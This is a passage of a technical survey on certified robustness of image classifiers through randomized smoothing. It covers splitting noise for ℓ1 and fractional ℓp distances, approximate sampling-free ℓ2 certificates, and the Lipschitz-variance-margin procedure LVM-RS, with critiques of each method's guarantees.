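Uniform noise does damage at high levels because many noisy values carry no information about the original pixel. If λ = 1.5, a noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely for every pixel value, and two thirds of noisy values fall in that range. Splitting noise hides pixels just as often, but it always gives a hidden pixel the value ½, so the network has one value to ignore instead of a wide range. At σ = 3.5, about 92% of the values in an image are hidden. With standard training at that level, accuracy on clean images was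 65.4% for exact splitting noise and 53.4% for uniform noise.

In principle, a network could undo this disadvantage, because a fixed formula applied to each pixel separately converts uniform noise into independent splitting noise. Levine and Feizi put a denoising network in front of the classifier and trained it in three ways, but the gap remained at high noise each time.

Later ℓ1 work has improved the certificate but still uses random sampling. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) obtains larger radii for the same classifier and noise by using the fact that a perturbed image must still have values between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues report 78.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, compared with 43.7% for uniform noise, but their comparison omits splitting noise. Their method passes the noise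 through a linear approximation of the network instead of averaging the network's answers.

### Fractional ℓp distances

Splitting noise extends to ℓp distances with p < 1, which penalize widespread changes more heavily than ℓ1 does. An ℓp distance raises each |δᵢ| to the power p, adds the results and raises the sum to the power 1/p. For p = ½, the distance is (√|δ₁| + √|δ₂| + …)². Changing one value across its whole range gives a distance of 1, as in ℓ1. Changing 100 values by 0.1 each gives 1,000, compared with 10 in ℓ1. A bound on such a distance describes an attacker who changes a few pixels drastically and perhaps a few others slightly. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed a defence when no practical attacks of this kind had appeared.

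When the spacing between splits is fixed, the probability that a split separates two values rises linearly with their difference until it reaches 1. The 2022 method draws the spacing at random for each pixel. Narrow spacings separate even close values and wide ones rarely do, so the probability averaged over spacings rises steeply at first and then flattens.

Levine and Feizi proved that the right mixture can match any smooth, increasing, concave curve g that starts at 0 and stays at or below 1. This mixture gives spacings w between 0 and 1 the density −w·g″(w), gives a spacing of exactly 1 the probability g′(1), and hides the pixel with the remaining probability, 1 − g(1). By the union bound, the smoothed score then changes by at most g(|δ₁|) + g(|δ₂|) + ….

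For ℓ½, the curve is g(z) = √z/α, where a larger α means more noise. The method hides each pixel with probability 1 − 1/α, which is 94% at α = 18, the highest noise level in the main experiments. If the gap between the two highest scores is d, the certified ℓ½ radius is (αd/2)². A unanimous vote gives d = 1, so the certified radius at α = 18 is 81.

Exact averaging is harder here because the spacings have unequal probabilities. Levine and Feizi solve an optimization problem to find a mixture in which every combination of spacing and split has probability n/B, where n is a whole number and B is the chosen number of passes. The mixture must stay close to g but never exceed it, which keeps the certificate valid. They list each combination n times and shift the list by a fixed offset for each pixel. The experiments used B = 1,000α, or up to 18,000 passes.

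The table compares this method on CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 splitting certificates converted to the same distance, using the best training method and noise level for each. The second column shows how many of an image's 3,072 values an attacker could change across their whole range while staying within the radius.

| Certified radius | Values fully changed | Converted ℓ1 certificates | Random spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
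| ℓ½, 10 | 3 | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| ℓ½, 40 | 6 | 28.7% | 42.3% |
| ℓ½, 80 | 8 | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| ℓ⅓, 90 | 4 | 35.5% | 55.7% |
| ℓ⅓, 360 | 7 | 24.8% | 44.1% |
| ℓ⅓, 720 | 8 | 6.1% | 20.8% |

On ImageNet, one model certified many images to an ℓ½ radius close to 80 with a clean accuracy above 50%.

As the exponent approaches zero, the distance counts the changed values, and the noise either leaves a pixel unchanged or hides it. This limit resembles older deterministic schemes against attackers who corrupt one patch of an image or poison part of the training data. In those schemes, each base classification uses only part of the image or training set, so any permitted corruption can affect only a bounded number of votes. If the winning class leads by more than twice that number, the prediction cannot change.

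### Limits of the construction

Computing the average exactly requires bounded inputs with few levels. Any image saved in an ordinary 8-bit format qualifies, including a perturbed one. The number of passes is proportional to q, so 16-bit images would need 257 times as many, or about 800,000 at σ = 3.5. For continuous inputs, one can still draw the splits at random, but the certificate is then probabilistic.

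The method also offers little against ℓ2 perturbations. The union bound adds up the sizes of the changes to all N coordinates, and this sum can be as large as √N times the perturbation's ℓ2 length. For CIFAR-10, √N is about 55. A unanimous vote at σ = 3.5 certifies an ℓ1 radius of 6.06, which by this inequality implies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.11.

Choosing different spacings cannot fix this. To match ℓ2, the probability of separating two values would have to grow with the square of their difference, so a tenth of the difference would have a hundredth of the probability. But any split that separates two values must fall in one of the ten equal intervals between them. By the union bound, the probability of separating them would then be at most ten times a hundredth of itself, or a tenth, so it would have to be zero. Levine and Feizi left deterministic ℓ2 certification at ImageNet scale as an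 open problem, and the sampling-free ℓ2 methods use other constructions.

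## Smoothing with few or no samples for ℓ2 perturbations, 2020 to 2026

Gaussian noise, the usual choice against ℓ2 perturbations, is independent in every coordinate, so the smoothed scores can't be computed by running through a short list of noisy images, as they can with splitting noise. To avoid the tens of thousands of passes that a sampled certificate needs, researchers have smoothed a handful of features instead of the whole image, trained a network to output the smoothed scores directly, or approximated the noisy scores with a formula. All three methods rely on approximations, and most of the published radii are calculated without allowing for the error.

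### Why the exact average is out of reach

A network with one hidden layer poses no difficulty. Each hidden unit adds up weighted inputs, so under Gaussian noise its total is also Gaussian, with some mean a and standard deviation s. After ReLU, the unit's average output is

a·Φ(a/s) + s·φ(a/s),

and the network's average score is a weighted sum of such terms in any dimension. A second hidden layer breaks the calculation. Its units add up values that are no longer Gaussian and that depend on one another, since they all come from the same noise. The average then depends on the joint distribution of the entire first layer.

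*Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) studied averages over a region of input space by encoding logical formulas as networks with three hidden layers. If no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere. If some assignment does, the average output exceeds a known positive value, so an accurate enough estimate of the average shows whether the formula can be satisfied. The paper concluded that even an algorithm that can read all the weights cannot guarantee a better rate than sampling, whose error shrinks as 1/√N with N samples. The proof assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly that no method of solving such formulas is much faster than trying every assignment.

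In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the strong version fell with it. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2026), in *Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT*, then reversed their construction. They write a network's average over a fine grid as the number of solutions to a single formula, so a fast algorithm for counting solutions becomes a fast way to average. The guaranteed error after N steps is

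N^(−c·√(log₂ log₂ N)),

which eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N. But c is smaller than 1/16 divided by the number of weights and biases. For a network with 100 of them, the guarantee overtakes 1/√N only when log₂ log₂ N exceeds 600,000, far beyond any possible computer.

Feischl and colleagues ran their experiments with an existing solution counter on networks with only 8 or 12 inputs. These networks output zero almost everywhere, which makes sampling hard. For one network with 8 inputs, counting gave an error of 1.5% in 3.9 seconds, while 134 million random samples gave an error of 48% in 5.1 seconds. For another, sampling was more accurate, with an error of 24% against 46% for counting.

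The problem remains hard even with faster counting. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network outputs zero on more than half of 2ⁿ specified inputs is PP-complete, even if the network is only three units wide. PP-complete problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. A smoothing certificate similarly depends on whether one class gets more than half of the votes.

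These results concern worst-case networks, and the limits on convergence rates matter only when the average must be very accurate. For most certificates, 100,000 samples estimate p₁ well enough. The average may also be easier to compute for some networks than in the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives sample-free procedures for wide networks with random weights. The worst-case results therefore don't rule out a good approximation for trained image classifiers, but a certificate also needs a bound on the approximation's error.

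### Smoothing five features instead of 3,072 pixel values

*Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (Kao, Ko and Lu, 2020) splits the network into a feature extractor and a small classifier, the head, and smooths only the head. The feature extractor, which has spectral normalization in every layer, compresses the image to about five numbers between 0 and 1, and the head turns these into class scores.

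For a single feature x, the smoothed score is the Bernstein polynomial of degree n:

B(x) = Σ f(k/n)·(n choose k)·xᵏ·(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, n.

This is an exact average over random noise that replaces a feature x with the share of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. If x = 0.7 and n = 2, the noisy feature is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.09, 0.42 and 0.49. If the classifier head returns class A whenever the feature is at least 0.5, its smoothed score for A is 0.42 + 0.49 = 0.91.

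With d features, the method tosses separate coins for each feature and averages over all (n + 1)ᵈ combinations. With five features, it evaluates the head 32 times at n = 1 and 32,768 times at n = 7. Twenty features require about a million evaluations even at n = 1, so smoothing a whole image this way is impractical. Levine and Feizi therefore class the method among those whose running time grows exponentially with the dimension.

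If the extractor has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the smoothed head has constant L₂, their composition has a constant of at most L₁·L₂. A radius of R in feature space becomes R/L₁ in image space. Kao and colleagues take L₁ to be 1, so they use R unchanged.

Bernstein smoothing limits L₂. If the head's scores lie between 0 and 1, the smoothed score changes by at most n per unit of change in any one feature, so L₂ is at most n√d. At n = 1 and d = 5, this is 2.24. If L₁ = 1 is valid, a gap of 1 between the two highest scores would then certify a radius of 1/(2 × 2.24), or 0.22. The Gaussian formula does not apply because the variance of the coin-toss noise, x(1 − x)/n, depends on the input.

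Kao and colleagues use a numerical solver, rather than either bound, to look for a point in feature space where the two highest classes tie. The solver starts at the image's features, and the distance to the point it finds is reported as the certified radius. But a certificate needs the distance to the nearest such point, and the solver may stop at one farther away, in which case the reported radius is too large. The equations also require a softmax probability of exactly zero for the remaining classes, which softmax never produces, so the solver can only return an approximate solution. The paper proves only that some positive radius exists, which is true of any continuous classifier away from its decision boundary.

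The value of L₁ is also doubtful. The experiments use a 110-layer residual network, in which skip connections add a block's input to its output. Kao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that each skip connection can double the Lipschitz constant. The network has 54 of them, so the provable bound is about 2⁵⁴ instead of 1. They also warn that the solver's equations are badly conditioned and may give inaccurate solutions.

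On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the method classified 87.4% correctly, compared with the 83% that Cohen and colleagues reached at σ = 0.12. At radii below 0.5, its reported certified accuracy was higher than both theirs and that of Salman and colleagues. It took 6.5 seconds per image, compared with 15 for sampling. The reported certified accuracy lies below the accuracy measured under a standard gradient-based attack, which is consistent with the certificates being valid but does not prove that they are.

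On CIFAR-10, smoothing slightly lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, from 63.6% to between 62.6% and 63.2%. On handwritten digits, smoothing raised accuracy under attack from 52.3% to 61.3% at n = 3 and reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.2 points. Kao and colleagues did not test on ImageNet because of the resources it would have required.

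### Training a network to output the average

Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, moved the work from certification to training. Gaussian averaging follows the heat equation, so one can smooth a function by letting it diffuse for a fixed time. They divide that time into five steps. At each step they train a new network v to stay close to the previous one, f, while keeping its gradient small, by minimizing the average over training images of

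½‖v(x) − f(x)‖² + λ·(σ²/10)·‖∇v(x)‖².

If the images were spread evenly over the input space, the exact minimizer would be the result of one implicit step of the heat equation, and the fifth network would approximate a Gaussian average of the original.

The match is loose even in theory. For the loss as printed, diffusion at noise level σ requires λ = ½, but Campbell and colleagues set λ = 5 on CIFAR-10, which with σ = 0.1 corresponds to averaging over a noise level of about 0.32. Real images are also far from evenly spread. More fundamentally, the loss never uses the original network's output on a noisy image. Two networks that agree on every training image therefore give the same first training target, even if they respond differently to noise and so have different Gaussian averages.

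From the linear bound on a smoothed score's slope, Campbell and colleagues derive a radius that takes a single pass to compute:

radius = σ·√(π/2)·(top score − runner-up's score).

The formula is correct for a true Gaussian average, although its proof contains two errors that cancel. The proof uses Salman and colleagues' constant, which is twice as large as necessary, and does not account for the fact that the top score can fall while the runner-up's rises.

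If the imitation is imperfect, the formula gives no guarantee without a bound on the mismatch. Suppose every score were within ε of the true average throughout the region. The gap could then be wrong by 2ε at the original image and by another 2ε at the perturbed one, so the last factor would become the gap minus 4ε. With a gap of 0.8, an ε of 0.05 would cut the radius by a quarter, and an ε of 0.2 would reduce it to zero. Checking the match on test images cannot establish this bound, because the bound must also hold at every perturbed image nearby.

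Campbell and colleagues obtained the paper's certified accuracies by running Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure on the new network, with 10,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, so these accuracies do not depend on the match. They are valid probabilistic certificates for a classifier that smooths the new network again, but they do not cover the network's own single-pass prediction on a perturbed image.

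The method is therefore faster only at classification, which took 0.005 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a CPU, compared with 0.048 for sampling. Certification took 13.6 seconds, compared with 13.7 for sampling. Certified accuracy was higher than that of the sampled methods on CIFAR-10. It was lower on ImageNet, which Campbell and colleagues attribute to stopping the training early. The CIFAR-10 network was only slightly more robust to direct attack than an undefended one. The median successful perturbation had a length of 0.54 instead of 0.49 with one attack, and 0.77 instead of 0.71 with another.

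Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train an imitator on better data and measure its errors. They first run ordinary sampling on the training images, then fine-tune a copy of the base classifier to predict the resulting vote shares from the clean image. On a separate calibration set, they compare the imitator's top probability q with a confidence bound from sampling. From these differences they choose an offset δ large enough to cover all but a small share γ of images, and certify

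radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(q − δ).

If each calibration bound fails with probability β, the radius for a new image is valid with probability at least 1 − β − γ. The same guarantee covers the imitator's agreement with the smoothed classifier at that image if the radius is positive.

This probability is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. In ordinary smoothing, the risk α applies to each image separately, including one an attacker has chosen. A perturbed image does not come from the calibration distribution, so the imitator's prediction may differ from the smoothed classifier's even when the perturbation has not changed the latter. The fixed offset also caps the radius. If δ were 0.05, the cap would be 1.64σ, compared with 3.81σ for ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples at α = 0.001.

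Within these limits, the method's certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of that obtained by sampling, using one pass instead of up to 10,000. After roughly 100,000 images, the method has saved as much computation as its initial sampling and training required.

### Approximating the noisy scores with a formula

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the 2026 method of Lin and colleagues, needs neither a second network nor noisy training images. It works on an ordinary classifier in five steps:

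1. Run the clean image through all layers but the last to get its features, and compute their Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of each feature with respect to each input value.
2. Treat the features as linear in the noise, so that noise Z changes them by J·Z.
3. Treat the last layer's weights as uncertain too, with a Gaussian distribution estimated from the training data. The raw scores are then approximately Gaussian, with a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ that have explicit formulas.
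4. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. For K classes, its parameters are αₖ = (1/Σₖₖ)·(1 − 2/K + (e^μₖ/K²)·Σⱼ e^(−μⱼ)), where the last Σⱼ denotes a sum over classes.
5. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and put a lower confidence bound on that share into σ·Φ⁻¹.

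The draws in step 5 take little compute because each is a list of K numbers and does not involve the network. The next table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sampling, trained without noise | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.8 |
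| CIFAR-10, sampling, trained with noise | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace-Bridged, trained without noise | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, sampling, trained without noise | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 123.5 |
| ImageNet, sampling, trained with noise | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
| ImageNet, Laplace-Bridged, trained without noise | 67.0% | 62.5% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

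The speedup is larger on small devices, which cannot process many noisy copies in parallel. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with the compact network SqueezeNet took 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9, a 494-fold speedup. On an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 took 2.8 seconds instead of 91.8.

However, the confidence bound covers only the sampling in step 5, so it bounds a probability under the Dirichlet distribution, not the base classifier's p₁. Lin and colleagues prove that the error of step 4 shrinks as the covariance of the scores goes to zero, but they give no usable constant and do not subtract the error from the radius. The proof also assumes that the Dirichlet distribution matches both the mean and the full covariance of the class probabilities. Its K parameters generally cannot match both, and the algorithm sets them by a different formula.

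No theorem covers the linearization in step 2, which is probably the largest source of error. Lin and colleagues justify it for small noise, but the noise at σ = 0.5 is many times longer than the perturbations being certified. For example, a classifier of single numbers might have a score that is flat except at zero, where it switches abruptly from B to A. At an input of 0.1 the slope is zero, so the linear approximation implies that noise never changes the answer. If the last layer's weights are nearly certain, the method certifies a radius of about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. But A actually gets only 58% of the votes, so the correct radius is 0.1.

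The first and third rows of the table show this error on real images. Both rely on estimates of the vote share of a network trained without noise. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a share of at least 84%, which Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports for 81.1% of images. Sampling proves a majority for the correct class on only 8.4%. If the rows describe the same network and images, as the set-up implies, then for at least 72% of images the formula gives a share of at least 84%, but sampling 100,000 noisy copies does not prove a majority for the correct class.

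The value of p₁ depends only on the base classifier and the noise, so calculating it differently cannot raise it. Sampling estimates p₁ with a known error, so the formula's estimate must be wrong for most of these images. Lin and colleagues instead interpret the difference from sampling to mean that their method does not need a classifier trained with noise. The probit bound also doesn't justify the radii for the new classifier that the formula defines, because the bound requires the scores at all inputs to be Gaussian averages of one fixed function, and this method uses a different linear approximation at each input.

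When Campbell and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network, perturbations of length 0.49 or less were enough to make it misclassify half of the images. It is therefore also hard to see how a similar network could be provably robust at 0.5 on 81% of images. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported somewhat lower certified accuracy for networks trained on noisy images than for ordinary ones, whereas sampling gives the noise-trained networks far higher certified accuracy. The method's speedups are real, but they compare the time needed to compute an estimate of unknown error with the time needed to compute a certificate.

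| Method | What its fast radius assumes | What the proofs cover | Cost per image | Largest dataset certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein smoothing of features | The extractor has L = 1 and the solver finds the nearest boundary point | The existence of some positive radius in feature space | (n + 1)ᵈ evaluations of the head for each smoothed output, plus root-finding; 6.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
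| Network trained to output the average | The network equals a Gaussian average everywhere | Probabilistic certificates, but only after smoothing the network again by sampling | One pass to classify; 1,000 to 10,000 passes to certify | ImageNet |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | Features are linear over the whole range of the noise, and the Dirichlet distribution fits | Sampling error in the Dirichlet draws | One pass, a Jacobian and 100,000 cheap draws; 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |

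## The 2024 analysis of Lipschitz constant, sampling variance and margin

Without a formula whose error is known, a smoothing certificate has to estimate the smoothed scores from samples. The number of samples it needs depends on how much the base classifier's score varies from one noisy copy to the next. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, related this variance to the base classifier's Lipschitz constant and designed a certification procedure to take advantage of it. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. (It also bounds the Lipschitz constant of a smoothed network whose base is already Lipschitz.)

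### Flat scores vary less

Let h be the base classifier's score for one class and Z the Gaussian noise. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the variance of the noisy score:

variance of h(x + Z) ≤ σ²·E[‖∇h(x + Z)‖²] ≤ σ²L².

A linear score with slope L reaches the limit exactly. The limit is useful because it does not depend on the input dimension N. A cruder argument gives a bound that does. The average squared distance between two independent noisy copies of an input is 2Nσ², so the average squared difference between their scores is at most 2Nσ²L². The variance is half that average squared difference, so it is at most Nσ²L², a bound 3,072 times larger on CIFAR-10. The Poincaré inequality avoids the factor N by treating the coordinates one at a time. Each coordinate contributes at most σ² times its average squared slope, and these averages add up to the average squared length of the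 gradient, which is at most L².

A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so the bound σ²L² is informative only if L is below 0.5/σ. This is a strict condition because smoothing reduces any classifier's constant to at most 0.40/σ, and the base classifier would have to be almost that flat before smoothing. The middle expression can be informative for more networks, since a network that is steep only near its decision boundaries can have a small average squared gradient.

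Computing L exactly is NP-hard for common networks, as Delattre and colleagues note, and an upper bound on it can greatly overstate the variance. Their procedure therefore measures the variance on the samples and never uses L. The inequality helps to explain why noise training and denoising make sampling easier, but it plays no part in the certificate. (Averaging an ensemble reduces the same variance at the cost of more passes.)

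### From low variance to a tighter bound

Suppose a certificate needs a lower bound on a smoothed score. It takes the sample average and subtracts an allowance for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier work used for scores other than votes, gives an allowance of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) whatever the variance. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample variance S:

allowance = √(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

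The first term shrinks as the standard deviation of the scores falls. The second accounts for estimating the variance from the same samples. The table compares the allowances at n = 10,000 and α = 0.001. Its last column gives the Clopper–Pearson allowance for votes with the same variance, where the top class has at least half the votes.

| Variance | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson, votes only |
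|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0186 | 0.0213 | 0.0155 |
| 0.09 | 0.0186 | 0.0135 | 0.0096 |
| 0.01 | 0.0186 | 0.0057 | 0.0035 |
| 0.001 | 0.0186 | 0.0030 | 0.0014 |

At the highest variance, 0.25, Bernstein's bound is slightly worse than Hoeffding's. At a variance of 0.01, its allowance is less than a third of Hoeffding's. For an allowance of 0.005, Bernstein's bound requires about 159,000 samples at the highest variance but only 12,100 at 0.01.

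Standard smoothing, however, counts votes and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound rather than Hoeffding's inequality. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) points out that this bound already adapts to the variance of the votes, p(1 − p). For votes, it is tighter than Bernstein's bound in every row of the table. Bernstein's inequality therefore makes averages of other scores competitive with votes but does not improve the certificate for votes.

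Voráček also proves that a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound is optimal. The ordinary version is slightly conservative because the count from n votes can take only n + 1 values. The randomized version uses a random number to interpolate between them. The gain is largest near p₁ = 1 but still small. With 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5, the median draw raises the certified radius from 1.91 to 1.92.

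Stopping early saves far more computation. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and all the intervals are simultaneously correct with probability at least 1 − α, so the procedure can stop as soon as it has decided whether an image meets a chosen radius. For each possible value of p₁, one of Voráček's versions places imaginary bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if that value were true, and it rules the value out if the stake ever grows by a factor of 1/α. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, this version needed an average of 531 samples to decide a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for Horváth and colleagues' adaptive sampling. At a radius of 2.0, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623.

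### Choosing how scores become class weights

A simplex map turns a network's raw scores into nonnegative class weights with a fixed sum, usually 1. Counting votes means using hardmax, which gives the top class a weight of 1 and the others 0. Hardmax produces the largest possible margin on each noisy copy, but an arbitrarily small change in the raw scores can reverse that margin. Delattre and colleagues give the example of a score spread narrowly and symmetrically around ½. Its variance may be tiny, but rounding it to 0 or 1 makes the two values equally likely, which raises the variance to ¼.

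Softmax changes gradually, which keeps the variance low, but it compresses the margin. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, lies between softmax and hardmax. It returns the set of class weights closest to the raw scores, often with some weights exactly zero. For raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, hardmax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

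Dividing the raw scores by a temperature t before applying the map makes the map continuously adjustable. As t approaches zero, both softmax and sparsemax approach hardmax, while a high t evens out the weights.

On the first of two invented images, the raw scores are (2, 1.5, 0) for 80% of noisy copies and (1.5, 2, 0) for the rest, so the top class wins and loses by the same narrow margin. On the second, the top class wins clearly on 60% of copies, with scores of (3, 0, 0), and loses narrowly on the rest, with (1, 1.2, 0). The radii are calculated with σ = 0.5, 10,000 samples, Bernstein's allowance and the full formula, (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

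| Image and map | Average weight of top class | Variance | Allowance | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, hardmax | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.39 |
| 1, sparsemax | 0.65 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| 1, softmax | 0.53 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 2, hardmax | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 2, sparsemax | 0.76 | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.33 |
| 2, softmax | 0.70 | 0.066 | 0.012 | 0.31 |

On image 1, softmax cuts the variance by a factor of 20 but certifies only a fifth of the radius, because the smaller margin reduces the radius much more than the smaller allowance increases it. On image 2, the softer maps do better, though the allowance again has little effect. They raise the top class's average by rewarding clear wins and penalizing narrow losses less. The choice of map therefore matters mainly through its effect on the averages, although the paper's title describes a tradeoff between margin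 and variance.

### The procedure and a gap in its guarantee

Delattre and colleagues call their procedure LVM-RS, short for Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Randomized Smoothing. It chooses a map and temperature separately for each image:

1. Run the network on a first batch of noisy copies and store the raw scores.
2. Apply hardmax, softmax and sparsemax at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50, and compute the certified radius for each combination with Bernstein's allowance.
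3. Keep the combination with the largest radius.
4. Run the network on a fresh batch, apply the chosen map and temperature, and compute the prediction and radius from these scores alone.

As in standard smoothing, the fresh batch prevents a choice that did well by chance from inflating the certificate. Trying the candidates adds little computation because they all reuse the same raw scores. The time per image rose from 7.10 to 7.11 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 6.46 to 7.03 seconds on ImageNet.

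The probit bound compares two inputs under the same base classifier, including its map, so it does not cover the case where a perturbed image gets a different map. Suppose the only candidate maps are hardmax and softmax, and σ = 0.5. On one side of a plane, softmax gives class A 0.55 and class B 0.45. On the other side, it gives A 0.05 and B 0.95. At an input where 60% of noisy copies land on A's side, hardmax favours A with a radius of 0.127. The average softmax weights favour B, by 0.65 to 0.35, with a radius of 0.193, so the procedure returns B. If the input moves 0.066 further into A's side, A's share of the hardmax votes rises to 65%, with a radius of 0.193, while B's radius under softmax falls to 0.159. The procedure now returns A, although the input moved by much less than the 0.193 radius certified for B.

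In an appendix, Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of classifier depends on the input, and state the guarantee for the classifier chosen at x. But an attacker faces the whole procedure, including that choice. This gap resembles the one that arises when σ varies between inputs, but it is easier to close, because fixing one map and temperature for all images would restore the ordinary guarantee. The results below do not use a fixed choice.

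### Results on denoised images

The main tests use the models from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, which remove the noise with a diffusion model and then classify the image with a vision transformer. Neither part needs retraining for LVM-RS. For each radius, the table gives the best certified accuracy across three noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0). The tests use 100,000 samples on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet, with α = 0.001.

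| Dataset and procedure | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, votes | 86.72% | 58.25% | 29.91% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, LVM-RS | 88.49% | 60.22% | 32.35% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, votes | 79.88% | 69.57% | 51.55% | 36.04% | 25.53% | 14.01% |
| ImageNet, LVM-RS | 80.66% | 69.84% | 53.85% | 36.04% | 27.43% | 14.31% |

Certified accuracy rose by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by between 0 and 2.3 points on ImageNet. For an ImageNet network from Salman and colleagues, it rose from 62.42% to 63.43% at a radius of 0.5 and from 51.24% to 51.39% at a radius of 0.7.

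The gains are much larger when the noise level is fixed at a high value. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 33.08% to 43.19% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.05% to 55.56% on ImageNet. The table shows little of this gain because a lower noise level gives better results at small radii anyway.

The ImageNet figure at radius 3.0 cannot come from the procedure as described. With 10,000 samples, Bernstein's allowance is at least 0.0018 even if the scores never vary, which limits the radius to 2.92 at σ = 1.0. The code may switch to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which allows a radius of up to 3.20, when it selects hardmax. This would also explain the identical results at radius 1.5, which Bernstein's bound cannot reach at σ = 0.5.

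### How much comes from the runner-up's score

LVM-RS also differs from standard smoothing by estimating the runner-up's score and using the full formula instead of the simple radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁). It can therefore certify images on which p₁ is below ½, as exact splitting noise can. The full formula should help most at high noise levels, because noise spreads the votes over more classes, and LVM-RS gains most at those levels.

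Delattre and colleagues say they computed certified accuracies with the full radius, but it is unclear whether this includes the baseline. The results suggest that it does not. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the baseline classifies 74.11% of images correctly at radius 0, close to the 73.5% that Sun and colleagues reported for a similar denoising model under Cohen and colleagues' procedure. LVM-RS reaches 79.79%, almost six points higher, as one would expect from a formula that no longer abstains whenever p₁ is below ½.

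Lower sampling variance can explain very little of the gain. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, sampling error with 100,000 votes shortens the radius by about 0.007. The baseline's certified accuracy falls by 4.8 points between radii of 0.5 and 0.6, so knowing p₁ exactly would add roughly 0.4 points. LVM-RS adds 5.05 points, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the full formula or from the different averages that the softer maps produce.

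Voráček tested the formula separately, on a different network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, switching from the simple to the full radius raised the average certified radius by 22%, from 0.50 to 0.61, with the map, the votes and the type of confidence bound unchanged.

The appendix to the LVM-RS paper also compares the two formulas on some ImageNet images. At σ = 0.25, both give a radius of 5.89. At σ = 0.5, the full formula gives 1.28 and the simple one 0.59, and at σ = 0.6 they give 0.56 and zero. The trend is as expected, but the values are hard to interpret because, at σ = 0.25, Bernstein's bound with 10,000 samples allows a radius of at most 0.73 per image. The entries may be sums over several images.

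The ablation study does not settle the matter either, because it does not test hardmax with Clopper–Pearson bounds and the full formula over the whole test set. It compares Bernstein's bound with Hoeffding's on 1,000 ImageNet images, but it compares maps and temperatures on only one image, where softmax and sparsemax at a suitable temperature certified a larger radius than hardmax. On the evidence available, the full formula probably accounts for most of the gain, and the softer maps for a smaller part.

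### Confidence bounds for many classes

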